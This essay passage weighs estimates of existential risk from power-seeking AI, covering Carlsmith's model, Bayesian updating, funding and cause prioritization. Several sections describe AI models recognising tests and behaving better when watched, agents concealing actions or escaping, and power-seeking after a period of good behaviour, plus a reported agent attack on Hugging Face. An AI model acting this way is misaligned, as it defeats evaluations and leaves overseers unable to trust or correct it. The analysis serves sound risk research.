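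Reviewers who filled in their own numbers disagreed far more. Garfinkel arrived at 0.4%, and the philosopher David Thorstad at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Thorstad's estimate was so low largely because he gave only a 0.1% chance that safe agents would be much harder to build.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates objects to summarising such uncertain factors in a single average. If there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 41%, the average is 5%, but the true risk is probably 1%. Bates's best estimate was about 1.6%, and Bates thought the true risk was more likely than not to be below 3%.

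Someone who has to decide today should still use the 5% average in that example, because the unlikely 41% accounts for most of the expected harm. The spread matters more if research could show which figure is right before the decision, since there is a 90% chance it would show that the cheaper response is enough.

### Too many steps and too few routes

Carlsmith's multiplication is correct as long as each probability is fully adjusted for the earlier conditions being met, which is difficult. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and the chance of each depends only on whether AI is hard or easy to make safe, with both equally likely. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if making AI safe is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. The chance of all three happening is about 36%, because once the first step has happened, safety is probably hard, so the second step has an 82% chance and the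 third has an 89% chance after that. Multiplying the steps' separate 50% chances would give only 12.5%.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls this kind of mistake the multi-stage fallacy and thinks it made Carlsmith's figure much too low. Someone who expresses uncertainty by assigning 50% to every step will get an overall probability of 12.5% with three steps and about 1.6% with six, whatever the subject.

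Carlsmith also wrote a shorter version of the argument with three conditions, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares gave the same conditions 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He then used the same method to make survival look unlikely. In his example, humanity can survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. If those conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Soares stressed that these weren't his real estimates.

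Carlsmith replied that some claims really do have many parts. For example, nobody should expect to be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after winning the lottery. He also doubted that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions, because a less competent group of researchers might still solve an easy problem. How many steps an estimate should use depends on whether the steps could separately go either way.

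Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which is that Carlsmith asked whether humanity would avoid a catastrophe rather than whether it would reach a state where catastrophe was extremely unlikely. The second question makes success look harder, because humanity could get to 2070 without a disaster and still be in danger.

A model can also leave out other ways for the disaster to happen. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model *conjunctive* if the disaster requires all its conditions to hold, so the disaster can't be more likely than the least likely condition. In a *disjunctive* model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

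Carlsmith's model counts only disasters in which all of its conditions hold, and he acknowledged that it therefore gives a minimum even for the kind of disaster he studied. Somebody might, for example, build strategic agents out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objects that he treated the probability of one scenario as roughly the probability of every catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith thought the missing scenarios might add a percentage point or two. The attack on Hugging Face raises the question of whether they add more, because the main model involved was a prototype that OpenAI hadn't released.

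He deliberately excluded disasters in which AI helps people seize power or does catastrophic harm without seeking power itself. Suppose power-seeking AI has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and two unrelated routes have a 3% chance each. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10.6%, so even a correct estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI would cover less than half the total.

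### Four years without a catastrophe

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI hasn't caused a global catastrophe in the four years since. It is tempting to conclude that the yearly risk must be low. If p is the probability of a catastrophe in any one year, and it never changes, the chance of four years without one is (1 − p)^4. To find the highest value of p that is compatible with this record at 95% confidence, we set that chance to 5%:

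(1 − p)^4 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53.

Four years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly probabilities above 53%. It would take 29 years to rule out anything above 10%, and about 300 years to rule out anything above 1%.

There may be other reasons to reject an estimate of 53%, but the record hardly helps us choose between the figures people actually defend. Suppose someone thinks a yearly risk of 0.1% and a yearly risk of 1% are equally likely. After four years without a catastrophe, she should favour the lower figure by only about 51 to 49.

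The yearly risk will also change as AI systems change. In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner to discuss the possible dangers of GPT-2, an early language model. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) recalls attending as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but he now thinks he was "right for the wrong reasons", because the model was too incompetent to do harm.

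Most of our experience since 2022 is likewise with systems much weaker than today's. METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete based on how long it takes humans, has grown from minutes to many hours since 2023. Better safeguards could also make future systems less dangerous than past experience implies.

### Tests and small accidents

A model can sometimes recognise a test, an ability that researchers call *evaluation awareness*. It may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use, so tests may not be a better guide than waiting.

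Suppose we think a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A safe model always passes a certain test, while a dangerous one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. If a dangerous model would never recognise the test, a pass should lower our estimate to about 2%. But if it would recognise the test 90% of the time and then always behave well, it would pass 92% of the time, and a pass should lower our estimate only to about 9%.

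Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that treats a test as a game might attack a simulated company even though it wouldn't attack a real one. So we can't correct for evaluation awareness just by assuming every model is more dangerous than its test results indicate.

Observing models after release doesn't fully solve this. Carlsmith argues that a system with harmful long-term goals might behave well for years and seek power only once the risk was worth taking, for example if other AI systems had already thrown society into disorder.

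Harford thinks smaller losses might also help us judge larger risks, and at least we can observe them. He describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI models forecast disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Scientists extrapolate from smaller to larger asteroids in a similar way, but the extrapolation is much less reliable for AI.

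Suppose AI causes one accident a year that does $1 million of damage. If accidents become half as frequent every time the damage grows tenfold, a $1 trillion accident will happen about once in 64 years. If they become a tenth as frequent instead, it will happen about once in a million years. Four years of records would contain only a handful of accidents, too few to tell these patterns apart.

The pattern could also break down for the largest events. When an AI agent gets into a company's servers, engineers can shut it out and repair the damage, but this doesn't show how well people would cope if agents had also disabled the engineers' own systems. Harmless incidents in 2026 showed that agents will sometimes exceed their limits, but not how much damage a more capable agent would do. Carlsmith estimated that if power-seeking AI had already done $1 trillion of damage, there would be only a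 40% chance of it going on to disempower humanity, because people would try hard to stop it.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If a forecaster warns of a 20% risk and governments respond with measures that cut it to 2%, then most likely nothing happens and she looks alarmist. Carlsmith expects accidents involving AI to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. Nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors, and he thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted that nuclear weapons would be used more and spread further than they had by 2021.

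Another reader of the 2024 essay uses asteroids to explain why this makes a single probability misleading. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and governments were certain to divert it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but governments would still need to divert it. Officials therefore need to know the risk both with and without a given measure.

The risk without any human action is easy to define for asteroids but not for AI, because AI companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. To estimate the risk "without safety measures", a forecaster would have to imagine companies that didn't care whether their products worked. The Delphi study's two scenarios don't fully solve this problem, because the study didn't specify the stronger measures.

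A forecaster whose predictions keep failing can always say that her warnings prevented the harm, whether or not they did. It helps if she states beforehand which measures would lower her estimate and by how much, so that others can check whether anyone took them.

### Uncertainty about values

Better evidence about AI can reduce uncertainty about what will happen, but it can't settle how bad that would be. Suppose Anna puts the chance of extinction at 1% and counts only the eight billion people alive today, while Ben puts it at 0.01% but also counts 792 billion people who might otherwise live in the future. Both calculate an expected loss of 80 million lives. If research convinced Anna that Ben's probability was right, her estimate would fall to 800,000, a hundredth of Ben's, even though they agreed on all the facts.

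Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of infinite happiness is enough reason to believe in God. If extinction is unimaginably bad because it rules out every future life, preventing it becomes everyone's top priority at almost any probability. People who reject this conclusion object to how the argument weighs outcomes, so more accurate forecasts wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

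But people can consider extinction extremely serious even if they give no weight to future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% chance of billions of people alive today dying would justify drastic measures, which is why they insist on knowing where the 1% comes from.

Any probability of "existential catastrophe" combines uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about values. Carlsmith gave 95% to his final condition, that permanent human disempowerment would drastically reduce the value of the future. That judgment depends partly on facts, such as whether AI systems would have experiences or create a flourishing world of their own, and partly on whether such a world would make up for people losing control of it, which is a question of values. Estimates are easier to compare if forecasters predict something observable, such as the number of deaths, and leave readers to judge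 how much it matters.

### What would change a reasonable estimate

An observation should change an estimate only if it is more likely on one view of the risk than on another. Suppose someone puts the risk at 5% and then sees a safety failure that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Her estimate should rise to about 14%. If the failure is equally likely either way, her estimate should stay at 5%, however alarming the news coverage is.

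Even if faster progress in AI made it certain that strategic agents were affordable and that companies had strong incentives to build them, Carlsmith's other four probabilities would bring the total to only just under 10%. The total would then depend on whether developers can make the agents safe, and whether people can contain any that aren't. If the chance that safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones rose from 40% to 80%, the total would be about 20%, and if it fell to 10%, the total would be about 2.5%.

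Estimates of the risk should therefore rise if agents in ordinary use begin to hide their actions from people when nothing in their task rewards it. They should rise further if developers train this behaviour out of one model and it returns in the next, more capable one. Estimates should also rise if incidents do more damage each year despite better monitoring, or if companies release models that have clearly failed the companies' own safety tests.

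A reasonable estimate of the risk should fall if researchers could reliably find harmful goals inside models. To test this, one team could train a hidden goal into a model and another could look for it without knowing what it was. Success would be much more reassuring if it continued as models became more capable. It would also be reassuring if models behaved equally well whether or not they thought they were being tested, and if monitoring could contain agents that researchers had told to escape.

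Slow adoption of AI would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If large companies handed most of their important decisions to AI within a few years, that would be strong evidence against it, even if nothing had yet gone wrong. *AI as Normal Technology* includes predictions meant to test whether AI is developing as they expect. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main aim of AI policy.

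Exam results are much weaker evidence. At the time of the 2024 essay, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but were not very concerned by it, because the question defined human intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

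## Whether AI should come before other world problems

A high estimate of the risk from AI is not enough to show that AI should come before other problems. Even when a danger is enormous, working on it can be a poor use of one more person's time, because plenty of people already work on it or because nobody knows what would help.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* compares problems by multiplying three factors:

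good done by one more person = scale × tractability × neglectedness.

For the units to cancel, *scale* has to mean the good done by removing 1% of a problem. *Tractability* is the percentage of the problem that 1% more workers would remove, and *neglectedness* is the percentage that one person adds to the workforce. Suppose two problems are equal in scale, and 10% more workers would remove 1% of either. If 1,000 people work on the first and 100,000 on the second, removing that 1% takes 100 recruits for the first and 10,000 for the second, so each recruit to the first does 100 times as much good.

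The usual estimate of how many people work on AI safety comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which counted about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar tasks. 80,000 Hours thinks the true figure is a few thousand. For comparison, it notes that the Nature Conservancy employs 3,000 to 4,000 people and the World Health Organization more than 8,000.

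McAleese looked for organisations that work on AI safety and estimated the relevant staff at each, so the total could be too low or too high. Commenters objected that this method misses university researchers who do the same work under another name. But the count also included all 25 staff of a Cambridge institute where, according to someone who works there, perhaps a quarter focus on advanced AI, and the list contains one organisation twice. The comparison with the Nature Conservancy is also uneven, because it compares people who work on one group of dangers with all the staff of a charity that also looks after land. Still, 80,000 Hours says millions of people work on climate change or global health, and no plausible correction to the count would close that gap.

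Tractability is the weakest part of the case. 80,000 Hours admits that progress is much harder to recognise in AI safety than in global health, and that people in the field disagree radically about what to do. It still suggests that 10,000 determined people could lower the risk by 1%, which it equates with saving 80 million lives, or 8,000 per person. One person donating to global health throughout a career could save about 400, perhaps a twentieth as many.

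The 80 million figure requires a cut of one percentage point, for example from 10% to 9%. If the 10,000 people instead removed a hundredth of a 10% risk, leaving 9.9%, they would save 800 lives each in expectation, only twice as many as the donor. If the risk was 1% to begin with, they would save 80 each, a fifth as many as the donor. These figures leave out future generations, and including them could reverse the result again. But if only people alive today count, the ranking can depend on whether a guess that the work would cut the risk by "1%" means one percentage point or a hundredth of the risk.

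### How neglected AI risk was by late 2026

Funding for AI safety grew much faster than the number of people working on it. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main philanthropic funders, and its entries add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. These totals are rough because some grants appear twice and much of the 2026 column is guesswork. The bulletin lists an expected $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, while another edition on the funding site Manifund lists $200 million, although both editions total about $1.8 billion.

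The table sets these totals beside the figures 80,000 Hours gives for other problems.

| Problem | Philanthropy per year | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $6–10 billion | most of the $1.6 trillion in total climate finance |
| AI safety | $0.55 billion in 2025, about $1.8 billion expected in 2026 | AI companies' own safety teams, government institutes |
| Pandemic prevention | $1 billion | government spending |
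| Factory farming | $0.4 billion | public money for alternatives to meat |

AI safety now receives more philanthropic money than pandemic prevention and over four times as much as the campaign against factory farming, so the argument for prioritizing AI because donors ignore it is out of date. Governments, however, still spend far more on pandemics than on AI safety.

80,000 Hours assumes that returns are *logarithmic*, meaning that each doubling of resources does the same amount of good. Under this assumption, if spending triples, an extra dollar does a third as much good. The risk may also look larger after the incidents of 2026. Someone who doubled her estimate of the risk while spending tripled should think an extra dollar does about two-thirds as much good as before.

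Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects up to about $40 billion a year in new giving if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public and the new philanthropists spend a tenth of their assets each year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If a tenth of that went to AI safety, spending on AI safety would reach about ten times its 2025 level. But AI safety may not receive that much. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk have promised almost $300 billion to philanthropy, but without detailed plans for the largest funds, and some of the money may compensate workers who lose out to AI.

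TNW points out that independent scrutiny of AI would come to depend on the share prices of AI companies. A crash could cut the funding, and researchers may hesitate to criticise the source of their donors' wealth.

Donors can triple their spending in a year, but training experienced researchers takes longer. A good researcher or manager may therefore have become more valuable as funding grew, even though an extra dollar became less valuable. In March, Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The Counterfactual argues that expanding existing fellowships and research groups won't be enough, and that people will also have to come up with new projects.

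Some risks from AI are also much more neglected than others. 80,000 Hours estimates that tens of people work directly on the risk of AI-enabled concentration of power, compared with about 1,000 on keeping AI systems under control.

Attention to AI risk has brought opponents as well as helpers. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) describes Leading the Future, a political group trying to influence at least 48 races for the US Congress. The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain" AI development. OpenAI's president and his wife gave it $25 million, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $50 million. Money spent opposing regulation makes the problem less tractable for people who want regulation, however many there are.

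### An Englishman in 1780

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel questioned an argument for working on AI that many people find persuasive. The argument is that the distant future matters most, technology will probably make it very different from the present, and AI will probably cause some of the largest changes, so working on AI must be a good way to improve the future. He largely accepted the premises but didn't think the conclusion followed.

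He asked his audience to think about the wheel, steel, the steam engine and electricity. All of them changed the world, yet it is hard to say what anyone could have done early on to improve their long-run effects. An Englishman in 1780 who knew that industry was coming, and wanted it to go well for people today, might have had no idea what to do.

Garfinkel argued that importance isn't the same as *leverage*. A person has leverage only if she can find something that could go either way, whose outcome will last, and whose good and bad outcomes she can tell apart in advance. The inventor of the steam engine didn't have leverage if someone else would have built much the same machine a few years later. A choice with lasting effects also gives no leverage if nobody at the time could have known which option was better.

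The Englishman did have at least one good opportunity outside steam engines, which was to join the campaign against the slave trade. That campaign organised in London in 1787 and won a ban from Parliament in 1807. Someone who lives through a technological revolution may do the most lasting good by working on something other than the technology.

Three replies try to show that AI differs from steam:

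- A few companies design the most advanced systems, so a small number of people make the decisions that matter. As 80,000 Hours puts it, people are choosing to build and deploy this technology, which gives them some influence over it.
- Some of those decisions may be very hard to reverse.
- Few people are trying to influence them.

The first reply is good evidence that somebody has leverage, but an outsider may have none. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr foresaw a nuclear arms race and met both Churchill and Roosevelt. He urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before using it. Neither did, even though Bohr had better access than almost anyone. The heads of AI companies may also have less freedom than they seem to, if a rival would soon do whatever they refused to do.

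Garfinkel doubted the second reply. He found few examples of long-term effects beyond the US Constitution, the outcome of the Second World War and the major religions, which have lasted for thousands of years. He also thought people would struggle to judge what was worth making permanent while everything around it changed. He considered irreversible decisions about AI unlikely to come soon, even if progress was quite rapid.

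It is hard to predict whether an action will help, even over ten years. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, partly to gain influence over its approach to safety. People who worry about AI still disagree about whether such support made the technology safer or merely helped it arrive sooner. A more encouraging example is Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following July, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to investigate. Smith quotes Berger as saying that this kind of expertise clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. Berger is describing his own organisation's success, but donors did pay for the expertise before anyone knew when it would be needed.

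Despite his objection, Garfinkel favoured working on AI, for two reasons. He knew of no sure way to improve the distant future, and he thought AI work was at least a plausible way, which made it better than most alternatives. He also thought that fewer than a hundred people worked on AI safety and governance with the very long term in mind. McAleese counts more than ten times as many people in the field now, although that count includes people with nearer concerns. The second reason is therefore much weaker than it was in 2018.

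He also gave reasons to distrust the judgment of people who found the case convincing, including his own. AI is fun to talk about, and it is a pleasingly surprising answer to the question of what matters most. It had also become part of the culture of effective altruism. Outsiders feared sounding ignorant if they objected, and no one can yet check claims about the distant future against what happens. He worried that these conditions would encourage "justification drift", the pattern mentioned earlier in which the reasons change but the conclusion doesn't.

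80,000 Hours has more than once changed its view of which problem should come first, moving from global poverty to factory farming and then to existential risks. It has ranked AI near the top since 2016, though, and now chooses among several arguments for that ranking. It would have reason to lower the ranking if AI didn't change the world very much or very fast, which it says would be a sign of lower risk.

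### What a 10% chance justifies

80,000 Hours says the world should prepare for a rapid AI transformation even if the chance of one is only about 10%. This argument relies on expected value, under which a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth as much as saving 100 lives for certain, and therefore more than saving 50 for certain.

People often prepare for much less likely events. Most homeowners have fire insurance, though hardly any expect a fire this year. If the chance of a rapid transformation is 10%, a measure that would be useful only in that case is worth funding when its benefit then would be more than ten times its cost.

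That justifies some preparation, but to come first, a measure must also do more good than other uses of the money. 80,000 Hours reports that the best health charities can save a child's life for about $3,000. At that price, $1 billion saves about 333,000 children. Suppose a rapid transformation has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is 80 million, and a $1 billion safety programme would match the health charities if it removed about 0.4% of the risk. If the chance of extinction after a transformation were only 0.1%, expected deaths would fall to 800,000, and the programme would have to remove about 42% of the risk. Even with the same 10% chance of a transformation, the conclusion depends on what the transformation would lead to and how much the programme would help.

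A common objection to deciding by expected value is that tiny probabilities of vast stakes would govern every choice. A stranger might promise to save a trillion trillion lives by magic if you hand over your wallet. Even if you put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a billion, the expected value is a quadrillion lives. If you hesitate, he can promise more. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, and almost everyone thinks you should keep the wallet.

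It is hard to state a sensible rule for when to reject a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Suppose you can save ten people for certain, and someone offers a trade that lowers your chance of success by a tenth but saves ten times as many people if it works. A 90% chance of saving 100 people looks clearly better. But after 200 such trades, your chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 1.4 billion. To avoid that result, you have to refuse a trade at some point, even though each one looks as good as the first. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every solution to this puzzle has some unattractive consequence.

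People can take a 10% chance seriously without solving the puzzle. If a society ignored ten unrelated dangers that each had a 10% chance of happening, there would be a 65% chance of at least one happening. If each danger had a one-in-a-billion chance instead, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 in 100 million. An estimate of one in a billion deserves little trust, because it is much smaller than the chance that the person who made it has reasoned badly. At 10%, preparation makes sense even counting only the lives of people now alive.

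However, the 10% is the chance of a transformation, and any one person's chance of preventing a catastrophe is far smaller. If 10,000 people together cut the risk by one percentage point, each has on average a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. 80,000 Hours sympathises with people who would rather do something more certain, but argues that the world is better off if some people do the uncertain work together. Similarly, most aircraft inspectors will never prevent a crash, but aircraft should still be inspected. The analogy is limited, because we know that inspections prevent crashes.

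### If every century is dangerous

Estimates of the value of preventing extinction can become enormous when they include future generations. For example, 80,000 Hours says that if Earth stays habitable for 100 million years, there is room for a million generations at one per century. David Thorstad, who gave the very low estimate of power-seeking risk mentioned earlier, argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that people who think the world is very dangerous can't justify such large estimates.

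Suppose every century has the same value, v, which counts only if humanity survives it, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.

With a risk of 20% per century, that is five centuries' worth of value, because humanity probably wouldn't last much longer. Now suppose we could remove this century's risk completely. We would gain a 20% better chance of receiving five centuries of value, which is worth

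r × v/r = v,

or one century. If r were 1%, the prize would be 100 centuries but we would gain only a 1% better chance of it, which again comes to one century. So in this model, a greater danger doesn't make safety more valuable. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether r is high or low.

The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", when risk is unusually high but will later fall. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% for different levels of risk in each later century.

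| Risk in each later century | Expected value if humanity survives this one | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 2 centuries |
| 0.01% | 10,000 centuries | 200 centuries |

The estimates are astronomical only if the later risk is extremely low and stays that way. Some people think well-controlled advanced AI could keep it low by helping to prevent pandemics and wars, but it could equally make new weapons easier to invent. Believing in a time of perils also requires a fairly confident prediction about the far future, which people who hold this belief otherwise say AI makes hard to predict.

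Thorstad's result also depends on every century being equally valuable. If the population grew enormously, surviving this century would be worth more. Even a tenth of a century's worth of life for billions of people is a great deal. His argument barely weakens the case for protecting people now alive, but it is a strong objection to treating existential risk as more important than everything else almost regardless of its probability.

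### What else could come first

80,000 Hours ranks loss of control over AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics as nearly tied for first, followed by war between great powers, factory farming, the suffering of wild animals, global health and climate change. It says that choosing a different problem is reasonable, and that an excellent opportunity to work on a lower-ranked problem is better than a mediocre opportunity to work on a higher-ranked one.

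Of the other world problems, pandemics may have the strongest case for coming before AI. COVID-19 probably killed more than 20 million people and cost over $10 trillion, so the evidence of danger doesn't depend on theory. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that disease will reduce the world's population by 10% before 2100 at about 14%, compared with 11% for nuclear war and 2% for climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a similar toll from AI at 5% or less, though different people answered a differently worded question. People also have a much clearer idea of what to do about pandemics than about AI. Besides the masks and clean indoor air discussed earlier, governments could test wastewater for new pathogens. These measures would help against natural diseases, laboratory leaks and AI-designed pathogens, so they would be worth having even if the forecasts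 about AI turned out to be wrong.

The case for putting factory farming ahead of AI depends more on values. 80,000 Hours estimates that around a trillion animals die in factory farms each year. One campaign spent about $85 million over ten years persuading companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, sparing about a billion birds from cages for less than nine cents each. 80,000 Hours accepts that factory farming is even more neglected than AI but ranks AI higher because of its scale. Someone who gives substantial weight to a chicken's suffering, or less weight to people who don't exist yet, could easily rank factory farming higher.

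Climate change ranks low in this comparison mainly because so many people already work on it. 80,000 Hours also argues that it is unlikely to end civilisation. If the world economy kept growing by 2.5% a year, people in 75 years would be about six times richer than today, and a climate loss of 30% would still leave them about four times richer. But these figures are averages, and the poorest would be harmed most. With 5°C of warming, wheat yields in temperate regions might rise by 18% while maize yields near the equator fell by about 24%. Someone who cares most about the worst-off has good reason to rank climate change higher than a comparison of average incomes implies.

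Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, splits its money between AI safety and other causes. In July 2026 it gave USD1 billion to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. According to the funder bulletin *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, that is as much as Coefficient is expected to spend on AI safety all year. Splitting makes sense if returns diminish, because the best use of the next dollar changes as each cause receives more. It also protects a donor who may be wrong about AI.

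### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think AI deserves urgent attention because of the harm it does now. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms that companies were already causing, including worker exploitation, the use of data taken without permission and the spread of synthetic media. These harms have identifiable victims, and courts can hold companies responsible for them.

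80,000 Hours agrees that present harms from AI are serious, and lists chatbots that have encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, biased systems, and deepfake videos that trick employees into transferring money. It thinks lots of people should work on these problems, and adds that some research helps with both present harms and future risks. For example, a method for finding out why a model took an action could expose discrimination today and deception later. But some present harms, such as companies using illustrators' work without asking, need other solutions.

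Putting future AI risks first would have a real drawback if warnings about extinction made people care less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

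The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that worrying about one problem makes people worry less about another. But reading a few headlines isn't like years of news coverage, and the experiments measured concern, which has no fixed limit. Time does have a limit. A legislature can debate only so many bills in a session, and a researcher who spends the year on one problem can't spend it on another. Testing whether attention to extinction risk displaces work on present harms in legislatures and research would require tracking budgets, laws and careers rather than opinions.
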